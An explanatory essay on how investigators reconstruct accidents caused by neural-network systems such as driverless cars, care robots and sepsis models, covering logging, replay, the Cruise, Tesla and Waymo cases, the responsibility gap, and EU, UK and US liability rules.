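After a crash, investigators need to know why the machine acted as it did, and much of their evidence is what it recorded at the time. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that when a robot runs on deep neural networks, investigators cannot determine this from existing records. Post-hoc explanations of single predictions are not enough either, because an accident usually results from a sequence of decisions.

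Sometimes a useful recording exists, but the company withholds it or leaves the worst part out of its account. Laws or fines can address this simpler problem of disclosure, but they won't make the network itself easier to interpret.

### What a log has to keep

Suppose a car that uses the car-following policy runs into a lorry. In general, a system's action at time $t$ is

$$a_t = \pi_v(o_t, m_t, \xi_t),$$

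where $v$ is the software version, $o_t$ the current observation, $m_t$ whatever the system remembers from earlier moments, and $\xi_t$ any random numbers it draws. An investigator needs all four to recompute the action. The version is easy to overlook, but a company may have updated its whole fleet before the investigation starts. The log should also show whether a person took over or sent the car advice from a distance.

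The car-following policy has no memory and draws no random numbers, so three readings and a version number are enough to reconstruct a decision. A humanoid robot requires far more recorded data. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording the sensors (ideally without compression losses), the robot's pose, and the changing state and settings of its control software. Engineers can then move back and forth through a run that was too fast to follow live.

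Storage limits how far back a recording goes. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), an aircraft's flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. Both overwrite the oldest data. A 30-second recording can cover the braking before a crash, but not a warning that the driver dismissed five minutes earlier.

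### What a replay can show

The log shows that just before the collision the three readings were the same as in the earlier braking example, including a gap of 30 metres, and the car braked at 0.8 metres per second squared. The investigator feeds those readings into the same software version. If the output is again −0.8, the log is consistent with the software. If not, the log is incomplete, the software version is wrong or the hardware failed.

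The investigator can then change a reading. Suppose a bystander's video shows that the gap was really 20 metres. The network matches the hand-written rule from that example, so with the correct gap and the other readings unchanged it would have returned

$$a = 0.03(20 - 50) - 0.1 \times 2 = -1.1.$$

The sensor error therefore weakened the braking by 0.3 metres per second squared at that moment. Stronger braking would have changed every later gap, so the rest of the recording cannot show whether the error caused the crash. The investigator needs a closed-loop simulation to find out. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a tool that rebuilds a driving accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users, then searches for the object that triggered it and the software setting responsible. Identifying a setting is convenient because an engineer can change it, but a fault spread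 across thousands of a network's learned numbers may not correspond to any setting.

Even an unaltered replay may not match the original decision. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, explains that providers' shared servers can give varying outputs for this reason, partly because the number of requests a server handles together affects the calculation. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. For hosted models, the paper recommends reporting how often the replayed action matches the original. A car that runs its network on board is closer to the local case, while a hospital that sends patient data to a supplier's server is closer to the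 hosted one.

A replay cannot test a variable that the policy never received. Suppose the lorry's tail light came on a second before the gap began to shrink. Trying every combination of speed, gap and closing rate would not show the investigator that a person would have braked for the light. Tail lights are missing from both the log and the training data because no sensor captured them. The investigator would need outside evidence, such as another car's camera or a witness, to learn that the light came on.

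Even when the log contains everything relevant, a replay shows only how the action depends on the inputs. An investigator might find that a car would have stopped if a pedestrian had stood a metre further to the left. This locates the fault but doesn't explain what in the training produced it or give the company a reason that would justify the decision.

### Who holds the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by how much of the system the investigator can access.

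| Typical investigator | Evidence within reach | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Learned numbers, training data and logs | Tests of whether particular training data caused the behaviour, with reproducible results |
| A company or hospital using another firm's model | Logs, settings and records of actions | A partial reconstruction, and replay of the components it controls |
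| An outside regulator or response team | Inputs, outputs and timing, plus whatever the developer provides | Tentative conclusions from probing the system or building an imitation of it |

These are simplified cases, and real investigators often have an odd mixture of evidence. The outsider's position can also get worse with time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that if a supplier updates its model without notice, nobody outside the supplier can repeat the test on the version that did the harm. They list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem.

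The company that holds the best evidence tends to be the one with the most to lose from it. A regulator can demand more than the system's inputs and outputs, but it first has to learn that there is something to ask about.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

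Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the cause, and the technical explanation is fairly complete. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, but the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led the car to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It also failed to register that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, so the car moved off at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

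Exponent could establish this because the legs were visible in the recordings, unlike the tail lights in the drone footage, and because the software had recorded intermediate results, such as "side impact", that people could compare with the video. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering might not have produced any such label.

The failure was in disclosure. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise employees described the crash by videoconference the next morning to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report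 that also left out the dragging, although the rules required the report to cover what happened after the crash.

Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, so the regulator had a recording of the dragging that the written report left out. A second report, ten days after the crash, also omitted it. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise first disclosed the dragging under the reporting rules in an update the following month.

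California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to Cruise's summary of the order, the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met with the department the morning after the crash. IMPO's *Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty After Failing to Fully Report Crash* reports that Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Cruise agreed with NHTSA to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. After reviewing its earlier filings, Cruise amended four reports to add missing details about how the driving system had performed.

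In November 2024, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a three-year agreement with prosecutors, Cruise must pay a $500,000 fine and report to them annually on a new compliance programme. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, had reached a milder conclusion in January 2024. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's finding that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The later admission deserves more weight because it went against the company's interest, though companies also accept such agreements to avoid a trial. Either way, a better method for explaining neural networks would not have added the missing sentence to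 the report.

### Crash data in the Tesla trial

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties argued over whether Tesla had the crash data. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

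The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert they hired recovered the data. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there. If a recording is missing, whether through bad faith or poor record-keeping, nobody can check what the system detected. The plaintiffs had to find the evidence themselves, which people with less money or patience might not have managed.

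In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury did not make an engineering finding about why Autopilot acted as it did.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, as did a coalition including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment overturned, or the punitive award cut to three times the compensation. The reduced award would be about $128 million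 if the court counts only the compensation Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to be public.

### What US crash reports make public

Cruise had to report its collision under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers fully automated driving and systems like Autopilot that steer and brake while a driver supervises. The order applies to a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash.

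Companies have five calendar days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For fully automated vehicles, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

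NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three items confidential:

- the version of the automation system
- whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions for which its makers designed it
- the written narrative of the crash, or parts of it

A company must mark the exact words it wants to withhold from the narrative and justify the request, and NHTSA can refuse. NHTSA still receives the full text, so the redactions limit only what the public learns. Without the software version, outside researchers cannot tell whether two crashes involved the same software, and the narrative is where they would expect to find an account of what the system did. Consumer Reports (2026) objected to the redactions, calling crash narratives a valuable source for understanding how a crash occurred.

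NHTSA kept the order unchanged after considering such comments. Its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), describes the reports as an early warning that helps the agency decide what to investigate. NHTSA declined to require independent verification, partly because checking would delay the reports, and noted that it also consults police reports, the media and consumer complaints. It also declined to collect total mileage, so the reports alone cannot show which company's vehicles crash less often per mile. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

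NHTSA estimates that a company spends two hours preparing a report, including an hour of an engineer's time and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. That is enough time to describe a crash, but hardly enough to find out why a neural network caused it. Under earlier versions of the order, companies also sometimes misreported driver-assistance systems as fully automated, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

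### A stopped school bus in Austin

The order covers only physical impacts, so it does not require a report when a driverless car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone. Several Waymo cars did this in Austin, Texas, and the school district reported them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is examining these incidents.

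NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs a decision made on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

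A log of only the car's sensors and movements would have suggested that the policy detected the need to stop and then reversed its own decision. The record of the exchange with Michigan shows that a reply from there came in between. It does not show the reason for that reply, which could have been a poor image, a misunderstanding or haste. It also does not show why the car's software relied on a single reply while the stop arms were still out.

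In the account it released on 3 March, the NTSB established the sequence of events but not the probable cause. Waymo had told NHTSA in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after earlier incidents with school buses. If the car in the January incident already had the update, the recall may not have addressed the right fault. The NTSB is also investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. It had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account.

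### A flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Unlike a black-box model, this kind of black box makes a machine easier to investigate. It would store time-stamped sensor readings, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. The recorder would send no data back to the robot, so it could not affect the robot's behaviour.

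In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft technical standard for robots that interact with people. The draft requires the manufacturer's name, a responsible person's contact details and the times of the records, but the robot's version number, sensor readings, motor commands and "decision code and reason" are all optional. Some flexibility makes sense because robots have different sensors, and the team offered the draft for comment. But under the current draft, a manufacturer could comply without recording any of the robot's decisions, and a recorder that met only the minimum requirements would be of little use. Any recorded reason would come from the robot's own software, so investigators would have to test it as researchers have tested the written reasons of driving models.

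An invented case from Winfield and colleagues shows how investigators would combine the recorder's data with other evidence. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. There is no record of the fall, but the robot's recorder shows that it kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's other sensors. Its camera and navigation sensors were also producing faulty data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose presumably did not understand the problem.

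The recorder cannot show why the sensors are faulty. The investigators find out only by interviewing a cleaner, who mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex requires. They conclude that the disinfectant, which no sensor measured, has almost certainly damaged the sensors.

The investigators then draw a graph of causes, checking each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They find that there were two accidents. The robot did not cause Rose's fall, but several faults together stopped it from calling for help. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but it would not have helped, because its signal also went through the faulty hub. The investigators mainly recommend adding a backup connection through the mobile network and sending fault alerts to an engineer instead of to Rose, neither of which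 requires anyone to explain a neural network's decision.

### When the record is a patient's file

Recalculating a model's score from hospital records can produce a different score from the one staff saw. Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient a score of 4 at 9:30, while a laboratory is still analysing blood drawn at 9:00. The result reaches the computer at 10:15, but the finished file may list it under 9:00. An investigator who recalculated the 9:30 score from that file would include a result the model did not have, and might get 20, well above a hospital's alert threshold of 6. The staff would then seem to have ignored a warning they never received.

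The hospital therefore needs to store the values the model used, along with the score, the time, and whether anyone saw or muted an alert. The product name alone does not identify the software, because hospitals that tune the Epic Sepsis Model to their own records end up with different models. Even a complete log would omit anything the nurse noticed at the bedside but did not write down.

Reports to regulators mostly record outcomes. Winfield and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,624 adverse-event reports on robotic surgery that the US Food and Drug Administration collected from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, compared with more than 1.75 million procedures. These totals do not give a reliable accident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, and a report of a death does not prove that the robot caused it.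 Surgeons steered these robots, so the figures are weak evidence about policies that act on their own.

Three-quarters of those reports concerned malfunctions, such as a part that breaks or a machine that stops. But a learned model can do harm without malfunctioning. If a sepsis model gives a patient a low score because no doctor has ordered a lactate test, the staff may see no device fault to report.

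## Who answers for harm caused by an opaque system

A sepsis model may be working as designed when it gives a low score to a patient whom no doctor suspects of having sepsis. If the patient dies, the company can point to its test results, the hospital can show that it followed the instructions, and the doctor can show that the score was low. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame in such a case. Courts still have to decide who pays, and their decision often depends on what each side has to prove.

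### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual states what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it departs from the manual.
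3. A learning machine follows rules that it acquired from examples or experience. Nobody wrote those rules, and in a neural network nobody can read them.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict the machine's particular actions well enough to control them.
5. Conclusion: it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs, and that the responsibility gap would therefore keep widening.

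The robot pet keeps learning after it is sold. Most of the driving, robot and hospital systems described so far stop learning before they go into service, so their makers can test the same version as much as they like. Nobody can read these systems' rules either, but the fourth premise is weaker for them.

### Responsibility for choosing to use it

The usual answer is that people remain responsible for putting an unpredictable system to use. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) apply this to AI agents. They argue that people chose what the system would pursue, how it would train, what it could do and where it would run, and that calling it "autonomous" hides those choices. They cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected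 this and awarded the customer C$812.

The disagreement is about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Suppose a company finds in testing that its cars make one dangerous error per 10 million miles, and the cars drive 100 million miles a year. The company can expect about ten dangerous errors a year, although it cannot predict any one of them. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge in a footnote because it does not guarantee that a particular error won't happen. That seems too quick, since drunk drivers cannot predict whom they will hit either, and people still blame them for the risk they took. In another footnote, he allowed that the maker of a self-adjusting lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He called this a different point, but it is close to the one his critics make.

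The reply does not fully close the gap. If a company tested its car thoroughly, described the risks honestly and made the car safer than a human driver, releasing it was reasonable, and it is hard to blame anyone when it eventually hits a pedestrian. Matthias compared such cases to the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, where nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. But he discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can make a company pay without blaming it. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum can also demand an explanation from a company that did nothing wrong.

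A hidden variable affects what the makers could have foreseen. Engineers who train a car on drone footage can see that the footage shows no tail lights, so they are taking a risk they could have identified. The makers of the care robot in Winfield and colleagues' invented case may never have imagined that a cleaner's disinfectant would damage its sensors. Their position is closer to the one Matthias described.

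### The nearest human and many hands

Even when several people share responsibility, the blame may fall on the wrong one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system's actions. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator, as explained by EPIC, a network of ethnographers in industry. Elish drew on the history of aviation, nuclear power and automated warfare. In aviation, the focus stayed on human responsibility even as autopilots replaced human action, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*.

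In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she bore some of the blame, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the people who had designed the software and its supervision did not face charges.

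In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the problem of many hands. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a result that no individual seems accountable for it. This differs from Matthias's gap because each person may have fully controlled a small part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that people and machines in such systems affect one another, which makes it harder to link any one person to the harm.

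The table applies the three ideas to the Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Matthias's robot pet, and a sepsis model that treats a missing lactate test as a sign of health.

| Case | What the makers might call unpredictable | Nearest human | Other people who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car passes school bus | A wrong answer from a remote assistant at that moment | The assistant who answered "No" | Engineers who let one answer settle the matter, and managers who approved the software |
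| Robot pet injures child | The discovery that galloping saves power | The parents who switched it on | Designers who rewarded long battery life, and the company that sold the robot for use in homes |
| Sepsis model misses patient | The low score for this particular patient | The doctor who waited | Developers who chose the inputs, and hospital staff who set the alert threshold |

The claim that the harm was unpredictable is weakest for the school bus, since anyone could foresee that assistants would sometimes be wrong. It is stronger for the robot pet. The sepsis developers might once have said they could not have foreseen the problem, but in 2023 Prasad and colleagues described the danger of missing lactate tests, so a developer who now repeats the mistake has little excuse.

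Companies often respond to such concerns by keeping a person in charge of the final decision. Medsker and Virmani argue that this protects the company more than the public unless the person knows why the system proposes an action, has time to consider it, and can stop it. A doctor who sees only a sepsis score has time to consider it and can overrule it, but doesn't know why the system produced it. Someone supervising a car may be able to brake but have only a second or two to do so.

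### The new EU rules on defective products

Product liability avoids much of the argument about blame. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May 2026. Rules from 1985 still apply to older products.

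Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Because a directive binds states and not companies, a person injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law for a while. Northern Ireland must also adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but Great Britain does not have to.

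The directive counts software as a product, whether or not it is built into a machine. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. "Manufacturer" includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that builds its own sepsis model could qualify. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that appear later through software under its control, and the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, mention machine-learning algorithms in this context. The maker of the robot pet therefore could not escape liability merely because the robot learned to gallop after it was sold.

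The rules also help when several parties contribute to the harm. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. A mistake by a third party does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a defective sepsis model and a careless doctor both contributed to a patient's injury, the manufacturer could not reduce the patient's claim by blaming the doctor. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the claim, however.

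A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and consider trade secrets, but it can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form and sometimes to compile new documents.

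The court must also presume part of the case in these situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
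| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works to show that they face such difficulty. They still have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The row on disclosure would matter in a dispute like the Tesla trial, where the plaintiffs had to recover crash data themselves. Under the new rules, if a company failed to produce a recording it held, the court could presume a defect.

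### A hidden variable in court

These rules work well if the failure is obvious from outside the system. A driverless car that runs into a braking lorry has not provided the safety people expect. The claimant does not need to know that the training data lacked tail lights, or that tail lights had anything to do with the crash.

A medical claim is harder to prove because a single missed case does not show that the model is defective. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, a model will miss four in ten even when it performs as advertised.

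The invented hospital that left severity out of its records shows how a company might defeat the presumption. Suppose a company trains a neural network on those records, and it recommends treating nobody. The hospital follows this advice, and a severely ill patient dies. Her family argues that the policy is probably defective and that they cannot be expected to analyze a neural network. The company hands over all its data, which show a lower death rate among untreated patients. Off-policy evaluation also favors the policy, so the policy appears to save lives. To rebut this evidence, the family would need something from outside the records, such as a clinical trial or a doctor's testimony that the sickest patients used to get the treatment.

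Even if the court learned about severity, the family could struggle to prove causation. Of every 100 severely ill patients, 50 die without treatment and 40 die with it. If the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the chance that its absence caused a given death is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.50} = 20\%.$$

If a court required each family to show that the policy more likely than not caused the death, it could reject all 50 claims, even though the policy had caused ten of the deaths. The directive would help the families by letting the court presume a causal link if the harm is typical of the defect, but the company could use the 20% figure to rebut that presumption. Rules based on individual claims do not deal well with a policy that makes many patients slightly less likely to survive.

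Time limits add to the difficulty, since a fault like this can take years to notice. A claimant has three years to bring a claim from when they should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product first reached the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

The company has another defence if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. This defence should fail for most hidden variables, because researchers have warned about them for decades. In the invented hospital, a randomised trial could have exposed the harm even if nobody had thought of severity. A court might be more willing to accept the defence if a trial would have been impractical.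 Member states can also exclude the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering.

The directive does not cover claims that a doctor or hospital was careless, which remain under national law. A separate EU proposal would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

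### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI for emergency patient triage.

| Duty | Main requirements | Does it reach a variable missing from the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers must examine their assumptions about what the data represent and identify relevant gaps. The data must be relevant, representative enough and as complete as possible for the purpose. | Yes, if somebody notices the gap |
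| Logs | The system must record events automatically. Developers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. | Rarely, since a log cannot contain what no sensor or person recorded |
| Transparency | Instructions must help users interpret the output and must describe accuracy, limits and known risks. | Only if the developer knows about the gap |
| Human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. | Sometimes, if the person can see what the system cannot |

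The duty on data comes closest to addressing the problem. It would oblige the developer of a car trained on drone footage to consider whether the missing tail lights matter. But inspecting the records cannot reveal every gap, as the example of two invented hospitals with identical records showed. Human oversight might help in medical care, since emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study knew something that the standard risk score left out.

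These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

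- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the manufacturer may keep selling new units of the same system. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A hospital could therefore keep using an older sepsis model for years without these protections. It is unclear whether retraining the model on the hospital's own records would count as a significant change.

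The delay also weakens the new liability rules. A court must presume a product is defective if it lacks logging required by law, but until the AI Act's logging duty takes effect, claimants will need to find a logging requirement in another law.

This part of the AI Act largely does not apply to cars. EU law on vehicle approval governs them, and the Act's duties apply only to the extent that the EU writes similar requirements into that law.

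### Robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

The amendment did much the same for robots by moving machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover data, logging, human oversight, monitoring of products after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

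The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already contains some rules for machines whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An independent body must assess such a system if it performs a safety function. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This is stricter than Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for social robots, which makes recording decisions optional. However, under the regulation, these records are for authorities checking that the machine complies. An injured worker would probably have to request them through a liability claim.

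Under the amended AI Act, the developer's intended purpose determines whether an AI system has a "safety function", and a system meant only to improve performance or convenience does not have one. A module that stops a robot arm when someone comes near counts. A policy for picking up plastic cups may not, even if it grips too hard, as the one Sarusi trained without force data did. The worst hidden variables in robotics may therefore be in policies that the rules treat as ordinary task software. It is also unclear whether "evolving" behaviour includes that of a network that stopped learning before it was sold.

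### Driverless cars in Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the liability of the person in the driving seat more directly than the EU rules do. When an approved car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Responsibility passes to a company the government has authorised for that purpose, and a car with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. These companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the government or falsify it, and their senior managers can be liable too. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

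The Act's safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car can fail this standard because of a hidden variable that nobody has identified. For example, careful drivers watch tail lights, so a car that reacts later than they do could fall short even if its makers could not explain why.

Compensation follows an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove a defect, and the insurer handles any dispute about the neural network. This is the most useful of these rules for someone hit by a car with an unknown fault. The protection is still mostly for the future. In June 2025 the government said that it would allow small pilot services from spring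 2026 and bring the full 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, compensation for a crash depends mainly on state law. A plaintiff usually has to prove that the company was careless or that the car was defective, and there is no general presumption like the EU's to help in technically complex cases. Broad access to the company's documents partly makes up for that. Juries can also divide responsibility, as the Tesla jury did when it assigned the company 33%.

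Regulators can act without proof of what went wrong inside the network. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had entered a closed work zone, and NHTSA can seek a recall if a vehicle behaves unsafely. A California law in effect since July 2026 also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers had no driver to ticket. All these powers depend on visible behaviour, so authorities can respond to a mistake caused by a hidden variable only after the car has started to make it.

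### Medical AI in the United States

A 2016 US statute exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), provided that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and the software does not analyse medical images. A black box should therefore face more scrutiny than a readable model, but a readable model trained on the invented hospital's records would be just as misleading.

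Software that the FDA regulates usually reaches the market by being substantially equivalent to an existing device. Developers often support their applications with results from past patient records, which can have the same gaps as the training data. Patients injured by a device cleared this way can generally sue the manufacturer under state law. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks most such claims over devices that went through the FDA's full approval process.

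The doctor is easier to hold liable than the manufacturer. Courts judge doctors by what a competent colleague would have done, and a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If the manufacturer knows that a sepsis score is unreliable for patients without a lactate test, a line in the manual could shift much of the responsibility to the doctor. If nobody knows, the patient's family would have to show that the manufacturer should have found out. Courts have also disagreed about whether software on its own is a product, but the new EU directive defines it as one.

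### The order to UnitedHealth

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows how much a court can learn about an AI tool's use without examining the model's inner workings. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of public health insurance. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the program in place of doctors to deny care. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* cites a STAT investigation which found that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to remain within 1% of the program's predictions. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

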